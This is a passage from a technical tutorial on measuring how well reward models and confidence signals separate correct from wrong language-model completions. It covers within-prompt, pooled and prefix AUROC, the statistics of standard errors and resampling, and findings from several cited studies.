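Nath and colleagues used a design in which the two completions in every pair answer different problems. Both of their reward models start from a 7-billion-parameter language model already tuned to solve mathematics problems by writing Python. One had standard pairwise training. The other, called the Q-Function reward model, had an extra loss term on the network's internal representations of tokens. This term pulls the representation of a token in the preferred solution towards that of a later token in the same solution, and pushes it away from those of tokens in the rejected solution.

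For the test, the starting language model solved each problem once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The reward models' training problems came from the training sets of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH. The other five tests contain problems from other sources.

| Test | Completions correct | AUROC, standard training | AUROC, Q-Function | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
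| GSM8K | 75.9% | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.047 |
| MATH | 43.6% | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.090 |
| algebra222 | 65.6% | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.029 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1% | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.013 |
| ASDiv | 77.7% | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| MAWPS | 93.5% | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.044 |
| SVAMP | 79.6% | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.080 |

With one completion per problem, $\pi$ is zero. The 0.852 on GSM8K means that a random correct solution outscored a random wrong solution to a different problem 85% of the time. A reward model could get a similar AUROC by recognising good solutions, easy problems, or both, and this design can't distinguish between these explanations.

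The Q-Function training might also raise AUROC simply by making scores more comparable across problems. Standard pairwise loss doesn't constrain the overall level of scores on each problem, whereas the extra term depends on each similarity individually. In a check on unfinished GSM8K solutions, Nath and colleagues found that the model's scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with similarity to one fixed vector, the average representation of all the preferred training solutions. Because that vector is the same for every problem, it could help put the scores on a common scale.

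Another of their experiments shows that this can't be the whole explanation. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and selected the one each reward model scored highest. On MATH, the selected solution was correct 43.8% of the time with the standard model and 51.7% with the Q-Function model, while 40.2% of all samples were correct. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 80.8%, 84.6% and 74.9%. Each selection was among solutions to the same problem, so the Q-Function model is better at those comparisons too. The standard model's small advantage over a random choice on MATH suggests that its within-problem ranking was weak.

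### Thirty-two completions, rescaled and pooled

Frick and colleagues had each of their four language models write 32 completions to a prompt. They dropped prompts where all 32 were right or all were wrong. They also dropped those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right, except on tests with very few valid options. Outside those tests, each remaining prompt has between 4 and 28 correct completions, and so at least 112 pairs of one correct and one incorrect completion. The benchmark has 2,555 prompts, about 511 for each of its five tests.

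To compute AUROC, they first rescaled the scores on each prompt to run from 0 to 1,

$$\tilde s = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

and then drew one ROC curve from the rescaled scores of many prompts. The rescaling removes $c(x)$, so the ease-only model no longer gains anything from ease. But the result still isn't a within-prompt AUROC, because nearly all the pairs still cross prompts.

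Rescaling gives each prompt's top completion a 1 and its bottom completion a 0, however many are correct. Suppose a reward model ranks the completions to the two example prompts perfectly, with evenly spaced scores. On the easy prompt, the lowest-ranked correct completion gets 1/9 after rescaling. On the hard prompt, the highest-ranked wrong completion gets 8/9. There are 81 pairs of a correct completion to the easy prompt and a wrong completion to the hard prompt. After rescaling, 45 are in the right order, 8 are ties and 28 are in the wrong order. The pooled AUROC is 0.68, even though the reward model makes no mistakes within either prompt. The easy prompt, with 90% of its completions correct, and the hard prompt, with 10%, would both just pass the benchmark's filter.

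One extreme score can also distort the rescaling. For example, two prompts might each have five correct completions scoring 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and five wrong ones scoring 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. After rescaling and pooling, the AUROC is 1. If the worst completion to one prompt is instead gibberish that scores −81, the order within that prompt stays the same, but the range grows from 9 to 90 and the other nine completions move into the top tenth of the scale. The four other wrong completions to that prompt now have rescaled scores above 0.91, higher than all but one of the correct completions to the other prompt. This puts 16 of the 100 pairs in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 0.84. Replacing scores with their ranks on each prompt would fix this example but not the previous one, where the scores were already evenly spaced.

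Frick and colleagues report AUROCs for 14 scorers. Averages over the five tests range from 0.474 for a baseline that uses only length to 0.682 for Athene-RM-70B. The lowest average for a trained reward model is 0.500. The highest AUROC on any single test is 0.792, on MMLU-Pro, while no scorer exceeds 0.603 on GPQA or 0.605 on IFEval. AUROC also varies with which model wrote the completions. Athene-RM-70B averages 0.710 on completions by Gemma-2-9b-it and 0.648 on those by GPT-4o-mini.

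The same benchmark includes a measure much closer to within-prompt AUROC. Because language models acting as judges can't easily compare 32 completions at once, Frick and colleagues also drew five pairs from each prompt, each with one correct and one wrong completion, and counted how often a scorer preferred the correct one. With the same number of pairs from every prompt, this accuracy is an estimate of within-prompt AUROC. On MATH, the two measures compare as follows for the nine trained reward models that have both:

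| Reward model | Accuracy on same-prompt pairs | AUROC after rescaling and pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.79 | 0.760 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.73 | 0.718 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.659 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.71 | 0.673 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.70 | 0.691 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.617 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.65 | 0.660 |
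| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 | 0.582 |

Eight of the nine models score lower on the pooled measure than on same-prompt pairs, by up to 0.06. ArmoRM leads Nemotron by 0.06 on same-prompt pairs, but the two are level on the pooled measure. Differences between prompts in the share of correct completions, as in the 0.68 example, probably explain part of this. On MMLU-Pro the two measures stay within about 0.02 of each other for all nine models, so the harm from pooling depends on the test. Scoring all 32 completions with a reward model takes little compute, so an evaluator with these data could compute the AUROC on each prompt from all the pairs, rather than just five, and average the results.

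### Averaging over problems

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* computes a separate AUROC for each problem that has at least one correct and one wrong sampled solution, then takes the unweighted average. It uses 128 samples per problem for four of its language models and 64 for the fifth. Its scores measure confidence in an answer, whereas a reward model's scores measure quality, but the calculation is the same.

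The paper's purpose is weighted voting, in which each sampled solution votes for its answer and more trusted solutions get more weight. Votes on one problem don't compete with votes on another, so only the order within a problem matters. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) made this argument earlier, pointing out that the usual measures compare confidence across different questions. It introduces a measure of whether confidence separates right from wrong responses to the same question. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, the best-calibrated confidence signal in that earlier work improved voting the least.

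Within-problem AUROC can fall well below 0.5, the level of chance. Self-certainty, a signal computed from token probabilities, has an average AUROC of 0.664 on problems from the HMMT mathematics contest when GPT-OSS-120B writes the solutions, but only 0.359 when Ministral3-14B writes them. Weighting Ministral3-14B's votes by self-certainty would favour the wrong solutions on a typical problem.

A plain average counts every prompt equally, which is right if each is equally important in use. It also gives a lot of influence to prompts with very few correct or very few incorrect completions. With 32 completions, a prompt with one correct completion has 31 pairs, and its AUROC depends entirely on where that completion ranks. A prompt with 16 of each has 256 pairs. $A_{\text{same}}$ in the formula for pooled AUROC instead weights each prompt by its number of pairs. If a reward model had an AUROC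 of 0.9 on evenly split prompts and 0.6 on an equal number of prompts with a single correct completion, the plain average would be 0.75 and the pair-weighted average about 0.87. Researchers should state which average they use.

Either way, prompts whose completions are all correct or all wrong drop out, so the remaining prompts depend on the language model. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad science problems, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* had 73 usable problems. A stronger language model would solve some of these every time and sometimes solve others that GPT-OSS-120B always failed, so the AUROC would be computed on a different set of problems. Taking too few samples also loses prompts. If a language model is right 90% of the time on a prompt, four samples will all be correct about 66% of the time, making the prompt unusable. With 32 samples, that happens about 3%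 of the time.

### How precise the number is

A different set of problems would have given a different AUROC. When each problem supplies one completion, the usual estimate of this variation is a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_c-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_w-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_c\, n_w}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random correct completions both outscore one random wrong completion, and $Q_2$ approximates the chance that one random correct completion outscores two random wrong ones. The standard error (SE) depends on both because pairs that share a completion aren't independent. A 95% interval extends about two SEs on either side of the AUROC.

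Nath and colleagues give no intervals in their table of AUROCs for finished solutions, but we can use the formula to estimate rough ones. The algebra222 test has 222 problems, of which about 146 were solved correctly and 76 were not. The reported AUROC rises from 0.850 to 0.879 with the Q-Function model, and the standard errors of these estimates are 0.025 and 0.022. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.033, which is larger than the gain of 0.029, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

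They aren't independent, since both reward models scored the same solutions. A problem set that happens to flatter one model will usually flatter the other, and some of that shared luck cancels in the difference:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}^2 = \text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimated areas. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the standard error of the difference on algebra222 is about 0.024. The correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.8 before a 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. Finding out requires both models' scores on each solution, which the published areas don't contain.

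The evidence is stronger on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 problems (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *ARCHER*). The standard errors are about 0.012 and 0.010, so the gain of 0.047 is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, even without accounting for pairing.

An AUROC estimate can be imprecise even with many problems if correct or incorrect completions are rare. On MAWPS, the language model was right 93.5% of the time. At that rate, a thousand problems would include only 65 wrong solutions. With an AUROC of 0.775, the standard error would be 0.024, about the same as for the 222 problems of algebra222.

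All seven tests show a gain, which is more persuasive than the algebra222 result alone. But the standard error covers only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs, and Nath and colleagues list a single random seed for the reward models. They also tried other versions of the extra loss term and chose the final one from its results on these same tests, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Changing only which tokens the term compares moved the algebra222 AUROC between 0.821 and 0.879, and they reported the highest value.

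### Resampling whole prompts

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes that completions are independent, so it is wrong for a benchmark with 32 completions per prompt, because completions to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. For an ordinary average with 32 observations per group and a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the variance is 1 + 31 × 0.2 = 7.2 times what it would be for independent observations. At that correlation, the 16,352 completions to 511 prompts would carry about as much information as 2,300 independent ones. AUROC isn't an ordinary average, but treating completions as independent also makes its confidence interval too narrow.

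The simplest remedy is a bootstrap that resamples prompts. The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps every completion to each prompt drawn, and recomputes the AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* resamples problems this way to compute the intervals on its curves, which show how often a language model reproduces an answer.

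To compare two reward models, the evaluator computes both AUROCs on each resample and records the difference, which accounts for the correlation between them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the confidence a small language model states in its answers, used 10,000 paired resamples to put an interval around a change in AUROC. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a mistake, because they can overlap even when the paired difference is clear.

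The standard error of within-prompt AUROC can be estimated simply as the standard deviation of the per-prompt areas divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 73 problems and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 0.023. More completions per prompt make each area more accurate but can't remove real differences between prompts, so after a point it is better to add prompts than completions.

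*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shows how a small set of prompts can leave a comparison unresolved. On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among repeated answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, 0.31, against 0.21 for the language model's stated confidence. Stated confidence did better on a measure of how many errors remain when the least trusted answers are withheld. All these differences were within the uncertainty intervals. By the formulas above, a 95% interval around a gain of 0.029 on problems like those in algebra222 would just exclude zero with about 570 problems if $\rho$ is 0.5, or about 1,100 without pairing.

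### Matching the comparison to the use

Within-prompt AUROC suits any use that compares completions to the same prompt, such as picking the best of several samples or weighted voting. It also suits some training methods, including the one Dixit and colleagues use, which samples a group of completions to each prompt and evaluates each relative to the rest of its group. The test completions should be sampled the way they will be in use, because a greedy completion may contain different mistakes from those in a set of 32 samples.

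Pooled AUROC on the raw scores suits cases where a developer applies one fixed cut-off across prompts, such as keeping only completions above some score for a training set or sending low-scoring answers to a human. The shifted model would do badly there, because the cut-off would keep wrong answers to hard prompts and discard right answers to easy ones. Rescaling the scores by prompt would hide this fault. The mix of prompts in the test also has to match the mix in use, since a wider spread of difficulty makes it easier to get a high pooled AUROC.

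Even when scores are used for a cut-off, it is useful to know how much of the pooled AUROC comes from some prompts being easier than others, because a simple classifier that reads only the prompt could supply that part. One check is to replace every score with the average score for its prompt and recompute the pooled AUROC. If it hardly falls, the individual scores add little to the cut-off. This check somewhat overstates the prompt's role, because a prompt with many good completions will have a high average even if the reward model ignores the prompt.

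Scoring one completion per problem takes the least work and makes the standard error simple to calculate, but the resulting AUROC directly measures only how well score cut-offs separate correct from incorrect completions across prompts. With several completions per prompt, an evaluator can calculate both the within-prompt and the pooled AUROC from the same scores. Reporting both shows readers whether the reward model does well by comparing answers to the same question or by giving higher scores to easy questions.

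## Scoring unfinished completions

A reward model can score a completion before the language model has finished writing it, and some methods use these early scores to choose the next words. Prefix AUROC measures how well these scores separate completions that will end up correct from those that will end up wrong.

### The procedure

Nath and colleagues measured prefix AUROC at every tenth of a completion's length. The steps are:

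1. Label each finished completion as correct or wrong, as for ordinary AUROC.
2. Run the reward model once over the prompt and the whole completion, and keep the score at every token.
3. Pick out the scores at the tokens that end each tenth. In a completion of $T$ tokens, the $k$-th tenth ends at token $kT/10$, rounded up, so a completion of 237 tokens gives scores at tokens 24, 48, 72 and so on up to 237.
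4. Give every prefix the label of the finished completion it came from.
5. Compute one AUROC for each tenth, using only the scores from that tenth.

The table below reuses the eight completions from the first section. The last column gives their final scores, and the earlier columns add invented scores at two of the ten cuts.

| Label of the finished completion | Score at 20% | Score at 60% | Score at 100% |
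|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| correct | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| correct | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| correct | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| wrong | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| wrong | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| wrong | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| wrong | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| **Correct–wrong pairs in the right order** | **9 of 16** | **11 of 16** | **13 of 16** |
| **AUROC** | **0.56** | **0.69** | **0.81** |

Each column needs its own AUROC because scores may drift as a completion gets longer. If every score at 60% were 3 points higher and the evaluator pooled the 20% and 60% columns, every wrong completion at 60% would rank above every correct one at 20%.

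### Why one pass is enough

Most reward models built from language models process text from left to right, so a token's internal representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The layer that turns the last token's representation into a reward can do the same for any earlier token. The score at token 48 of a 237-token completion is therefore the same as if the text had stopped there, apart from small rounding differences.

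Cutting the text at each tenth and scoring the ten prefixes separately would therefore give the same scores but take more compute. The reward model would process 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5 times as many completion tokens and process the prompt ten times.

A single pass over the full text can't give valid prefix scores for models with bidirectional attention, such as those built on DeBERTa, a common base for small reward models. In these models, later tokens affect the representations of earlier ones, so a score taken at token 48 would already reflect the ending. The evaluator has to cut the text and run the model again for each prefix.

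Some reward models give their score at a special end marker that follows the last word of the completion. Adding that marker to a prefix presents it as a complete answer that stops abruptly, so the model may score it low. Reading the score at the prefix's last ordinary token avoids this, but the model may never have learned to score there. The two methods can give different curves, so the evaluator should report which one they used.

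Two quick checks catch most mistakes. The first is to cut one completion in half, score the half separately and confirm that the result matches the single-pass score at that point. The second is to confirm that the AUROC at the last tenth equals the ordinary AUROC. If it doesn't, the reward model's usual score probably comes from an end marker.

### Where to cut

Cutting completions at percentages of their length gives every completion a score at every cut point. But the final length is unknown while the language model is still writing, and a percentage cut can leak information about it. Suppose the correct completions to a problem are all 100 tokens long and the wrong ones are all 200. At the first tenth, the prefixes are 10 and 20 tokens long, so a scorer that preferred shorter text would get a prefix AUROC of 1. If the evaluator cut every completion at 10 tokens instead, the same scorer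 would score them all the same and get 0.5.

Fixed token counts remove this clue and match the way a system would use the scores during generation, but some completions end before the cut. In the same example, every correct completion ends before 150 tokens. The evaluator can drop finished completions, which here would leave no correct completions to compare with the incorrect ones, or carry their final scores forward, which mixes scores for finished and unfinished text. Either way, the evaluator should report how many completions had already ended at each cut.

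The best block size depends on the task. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) generated completions one block at a time and used a reward model to choose among candidate blocks. They used 32-token blocks for dialogue and film reviews but 64-token blocks for GSM8K, because 32 tokens were often too few for a whole reasoning step.

Another option is to cut at the ends of reasoning steps, so that no prefix stops halfway through an equation, but this requires a rule for finding the steps. For GSM8K, Quamar and colleagues searched for markers such as "Step 1)", inserted a special token after each step and averaged the scores at those tokens within each block. Some language models didn't number their steps, so the reward model had fewer places to score. Because completions also differ in their number of steps, the end of step three may be halfway through one solution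 and a fifth of the way through another. An AUROC "at step three" therefore compares solutions at different stages.

Percentage cutoffs are convenient for describing how scores develop over a whole completion. An evaluator should cut at 100 tokens to test whether a system could act on a score at that point.

### Prefix curves on mathematics problems

For GSM8K and MATH, Nath and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each test problem and grouped them into 50 sets, each with one solution per problem. At each tenth of the solutions' length, they computed an AUROC for each set and averaged the 50 values. They did this for both of their reward models, the one with standard pairwise training and the Q-Function model, which added the contrastive loss.

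Both models tended to separate correct from wrong solutions better when given more of the text. The Q-Function model had the higher AUROC at most points, and its curve had fewer large drops. On the five other mathematics tests, which used one greedy completion per problem, the pattern was broadly the same, and the standard model's curves were again more erratic.

The curves for GSM8K and MATH have 95% intervals based on the 50 samples. These intervals reflect how much the average could vary with new solutions to the same problems, but not with different problems or training runs. As with the AUROCs for finished solutions, part of the result could come from the reward model recognising easy problems, even at the first tenth of a solution.

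For each training pair, the contrastive loss picks two random tokens from the preferred solution, at positions $i < j$, and a second pair of tokens, one from anywhere in the preferred solution ($m$) and one from anywhere in the rejected solution ($n$). Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^C = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h_i, h_j)\big) - \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\cos(h_m, h'_n)\big)\Big),$$

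where $h$ is a token's representation in the preferred solution, $h'$ is one in the rejected solution, and cos is cosine similarity. The first term pulls the two preferred tokens together, and the second pushes the preferred and rejected tokens apart. Nath and colleagues multiplied this loss by 0.5 and added it to the standard pairwise loss.

The contrastive loss can use tokens from anywhere in a solution, so it trains the representations behind the intermediate scores. Drawing the preferred and rejected tokens only from the last tenth of each solution lowered AUROC even on finished MATH solutions, from 0.708 to 0.643. Standard training had an AUROC of 0.618. Each version was trained only once, but the comparison suggests that training on earlier tokens accounts for much of the gain over standard training.

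The method is inherently noisy because it treats all the tokens in a rejected solution as bad, including those before the first mistake. If both solutions open with the same sentence, the loss may favor separating two identical representations.

### Why intermediate scores may mean little

Standard pairwise training uses only the score at the last token of each completion. Two reward models that give the same scores to all finished completions therefore have the same training loss, even if their scores differ on every prefix.

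Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model that minimises the pairwise loss on full sequences may assign any value to a partial one. Their example is a model that gives 0 to every prefix and the proper reward only to the finished text. If AUROC were measured at each tenth of the completion, it would be 0.5 at the first nine points and reach its full value only at the last, even though nothing would be wrong with the model's training or final scores.

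The theorem describes what training permits, which is a wider range of outcomes than usually occurs. A real reward model uses one network and one output layer for all tokens, so what it learns about the ends of completions also affects its scores at earlier tokens. The standard model that Nath and colleagues tested had no training on prefixes, yet its prefix AUROC tended to rise with prefix length. Its prefix scores were informative but erratic, which the theorem allows and training did nothing to prevent. An evaluator therefore has to measure prefix AUROC directly and can't infer it from a good AUROC on finished completions.

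Rashid and colleagues also tested whether the problem matters in reward-guided generation, where the reward model scores the text so far with each of several candidate next tokens added, and these scores shift the language model's choice. They compared ARGS, an existing method whose reward model is trained on full sequences, with their own method, PARGS, whose reward model is also trained on prefixes. When both methods always took the top-scoring token, a separate reward model gave their summaries of Reddit posts an average reward of 1.57 for ARGS and 2.06 for PARGS.

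The standard errors were both about 0.2, so that gap is less than twice its own standard error if the two estimates are independent. Sampling tokens instead raised PARGS's score to 2.36, which the paper reports as significantly better than ARGS. On English-to-German translation, ARGS scored below unguided generation and PARGS above it, but the margins of error were larger than the differences. These experiments support training on prefixes, though they measure the quality of the generated text rather than how well the reward model's scores predict correctness.

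### Reward models trained on prefixes

Training on prefixes requires a label for each one, but human annotators find it hard to compare two unfinished texts, and most preference datasets contain only finished ones. Rashid and colleagues therefore give each prefix the label of its full sequence. If completion $y_1$ was preferred to completion $y_2$, the first 20 tokens of $y_1$ are labeled better than the first 20 of $y_2$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a full sequence starting with one prefix is preferred to one starting with the other. Prefix AUROC labels prefixes the same way, so it suits models trained like this.

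*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, criticises inherited labels. Suppose prefix P begins the best possible response and also two poor ones, while prefix Q begins a middling response. The data contain three comparisons: the best response beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the poor ones. P wins one comparison out of three, so training gives it a score 0.69 below Q's, even though only P can lead to the best response.

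In the same paper, Rashid and colleagues make a similar objection to controlled decoding, which scores a prefix by the average reward of the language model's continuations. If prefix P leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and prefix Q always leads to 4, P scores 0 and Q scores 4. They propose scoring a prefix by its best possible continuation instead, which would give P a 6. They argue that the target shouldn't depend on how the language model currently generates text, since the reward model is supposed to improve that.

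Whether P or Q should score higher depends on how the text will be continued. If the same language model will write one continuation without further guidance, Q is better, because it gives 4 every time and P gives 0 on average. If a search guided by a good reward model can find the best continuation, P is better.

Prefix AUROC labels each prefix by the outcome of one unaided continuation by the language model. This makes it a poor test of a reward model that scores prefixes by their best continuation. Almost any flawed start to a mathematics solution could still lead to the right answer, since the continuation can correct the mistake. A perfect reward model of this kind would therefore give nearly all prefixes the same high score, and its prefix AUROC would be close to 0.5.

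Process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, also train on prefixes. Some predict whether the latest step contains an error. Others estimate the chance that the solution will reach a correct answer, which is closer to what prefix AUROC tests. A valid step in an approach that is unlikely to succeed should score high with the first kind and low with the second.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the second kind, BetaPRM, in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. It reads left to right and gives a score at a marker after each step, so one pass over a solution scores all of its steps. Its training labels come from sampling 16 continuations of each prefix and counting how many reach the right answer. These counts are noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.125, so counts from 6 to 10 are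 common.

BetaPRM therefore predicts both a probability of success, $\mu$, and a concentration, $\kappa$, which expresses how reliable that probability is. The standard deviation of its estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For a predicted probability of 0.7, this is about 0.20 when $\kappa$ is 4 and about 0.05 when $\kappa$ is 99. A prefix AUROC computed from $\mu$ wouldn't reflect the difference. Li and colleagues evaluated the model on choosing among finished solutions and on detecting wrong steps, so their results don't directly measure its prefix AUROC.

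Labelling each prefix by sampling several continuations could also improve the evaluation. An inherited label is equivalent to sampling one continuation, so a promising prefix counts as "wrong" if that continuation happened to fail. For this reason, even perfect predictions of each prefix's chance of success usually give a prefix AUROC below 1. An evaluator could sample 16 continuations from each prefix and count each as a separate labelled case. This would make the estimate more precise, but perfect predictions would still usually score below 1. It would also take much more computation, because nine unfinished prefixes per completion would need 144 extra continuations.

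A model's name or design doesn't always show whether it has learned to score prefixes. Quamar and colleagues list a DeBERTa model among their process reward models but describe it as a general-purpose reward model trained on human preferences. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses a small network that takes as input the language model's internal representations at the ends of reasoning steps, but trains it with labels for whole solutions and uses it to rank candidate solutions. The network may therefore have learned only to judge whole solutions.

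### Agreement with the final score

Researchers sometimes check a reward model's early scores by comparing them with its final scores. This measures whether the scores change as the completion gets longer, while prefix AUROC measures how well the early scores distinguish correct completions from incorrect ones.

Quamar and colleagues made the first kind of comparison on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama-3.1-8B generated the responses, and the DeBERTa model scored them. The Pearson correlation between partial and final rewards rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's $\tau$, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. They conclude that partial rewards strongly predict final rewards.

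The high correlation after three blocks is not surprising, because the model scores mostly the same text both times. In the paper's settings for this dataset, a block is 32 tokens and a response has at most 128, so three blocks cover at least three quarters of any response. The correlation after one block is more informative, and it is only moderate (0.51).

None of these figures involve correctness labels. In the table of eight completions, the Pearson correlation with the final score is 0.74 at 20% and 0.91 at 60%, while the prefix AUROCs are 0.56 and 0.69. The scores at 20% order the correct–wrong pairs little better than chance, so an evaluator who saw only the correlations could overestimate how useful those scores are for picking out correct completions. Reversing all eight labels would change the AUROCs but not the correlations.

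Nath and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 or higher on unfinished GSM8K solutions, but both numbers in each comparison come from the same prefix. The correlations therefore show neither that the early reward matches the final one nor that it predicts correctness.

Agreement with the final score is still useful to someone who already trusts the final score and wants to save computation by stopping early. It needs no labels, so it also works for dialogue and other tasks without an answer key. But if the final score favours wrong completions, an early score that agrees with it will favour them too.

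## Reading the curve of AUROC over a completion

An unfinished completion could still end up correct or wrong, which limits the AUROC any scorer can reach on it. A prefix AUROC of 0.65 a fifth of the way through may therefore come from a poor reward model, or from a good one scoring text whose outcome is still undecided.

### The highest value a perfect judge can reach

Suppose half the prefixes at some cut have a 0.8 chance of ending correct and the other half have a 0.2 chance. A perfect judge scores each prefix by its chance. Of the completions that end correct, 80% come from the stronger half, and of those that end wrong, 20% do. If we pair a random correct completion with a random wrong one, the correct one comes from the stronger half and the wrong one from the weaker half in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. In another 32%, both come from the same half and tie. Ties count as half, so they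 add 16%. The AUROC is therefore 0.80, and no scorer given only the prefix can do better on average.

The formula for a reward model that ranks prompts perfectly by ease also gives this ceiling, with each prefix's chance of success $q$ in place of the share of correct completions to a prompt:

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}.$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average chance and $D$ is the average absolute difference between the chances of two prefixes drawn at random. In the example, $D$ is 0.3 and $\bar q$ is 0.5. If the two chances were 0.6 and 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.60. As more text appears, the chances move towards 0 or 1 and the ceiling rises, so a rising curve doesn't by itself show that the reward model is better at scoring later text.

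For some completions, whether the answer will be correct isn't settled until late. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cut solutions at 75% of their length and had the same language model write the rest again. When GPT-OSS-120B had been right on problems from the AIME mathematics contest, it reached the right answer again 95.5% of the time. On olympiad science problems it did so 66.0% of the time, and a smaller model, Nemotron2-9B, did so 45.0% of the time. These averages cover only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On the science problems, even a perfect judge that saw the first three quarters of a solution would have an AUROC well below 1.

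A low early AUROC can still result from a weakness in the reward model. Comparing it with another scorer's AUROC on the same prefixes helps to check this, because the ceiling must be at least as high as the best AUROC any scorer reaches, apart from sampling error. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models on preference pairs and tested them on the first half of each response. A standard model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 51.1% of the pairs correctly at the midpoint and 92.6% at the end. Nikulkov then added loss terms that pull each intermediate score towards the next one and towards the final one. Midpoint accuracy rose to 84.7%, and final accuracy stayed at 92.5%. The first halves evidently held a lot of information that the standard model's scores didn't reflect. However, the labels here are preferences, not correctness, and part of the gain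 could come from length, because the midpoint depends on the response's final length.

### What the prompt already gives away

The prompt alone can predict success. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear classifier on language models' activations, recorded after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be correct. It worked for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and carried over from trivia to other factual questions. A pooled prefix curve can therefore start well above 0.5 before the completion begins, so it needs a baseline value at 0% of the text.

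Data from Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, show how much this matters. They predicted correctness from the path that a language model's internal representations take as it writes. Their test had 43 problems from the easiest level of a MATH subset and 43 from the hardest, with three solutions to each. They also report how often each language model solved the easy and the hard problems, which is enough to compute the AUROC of a scorer that gives every easy problem 1 and every hard problem 0:

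| Language model | Easy or hard label alone | Their classifier, first 20% of text | Their classifier, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For the 1.5B model, the label alone beats the early classifier and nearly matches the full one. For the other two models, the classifier is 0.08 to 0.10 ahead of the label at 20% of the completion and hardly improves afterwards. We would expect such a flat curve if much of the signal came from finer differences between questions, although the results don't prove this. Using only the easiest and hardest problems also makes the prompt matter more than usual. Small gaps in the table mean little because the classifier was tested on held-out questions, whereas the first column uses all the questions.

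*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) included the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in its difficulty baseline. Reading the states that followed then added only 0.056, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.128.

An evaluator with 50 completions per problem can build a strong baseline by estimating how easy each problem is from 25 of them and computing the AUROC of that estimate on the other 25. With one completion per problem, they can train a small classifier on separate prompts. Scoring the bare prompt with the reward model is a weaker check, because pairwise training doesn't train that score to track difficulty. Within-prompt AUROC doesn't need a difficulty baseline, because it only compares completions of the same problem.

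### What the cut gives away

Cutting completions at a percentage of their length can reveal their final length, which is a clue to whether the answer is correct. Masoomi and colleagues stopped generation at 1,200 tokens. The 7B model hit this limit on 16% of its solutions to hard problems and none of its solutions to easy ones. A solution that hits the limit will usually lack a final answer and count as wrong. Its first fifth is 240 tokens long, longer than the first fifth of any solution that finished sooner, so a scorer sensitive to prefix length could identify it.

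To check for length leakage, Masoomi and colleagues also cut every solution at 64 tokens. The AUROCs were 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 for the three models from smallest to largest, close to the values at 20%. Length leakage therefore explains little of their result, except perhaps the 7B model's fall from 0.88 at 20% to 0.84 at 64 tokens.

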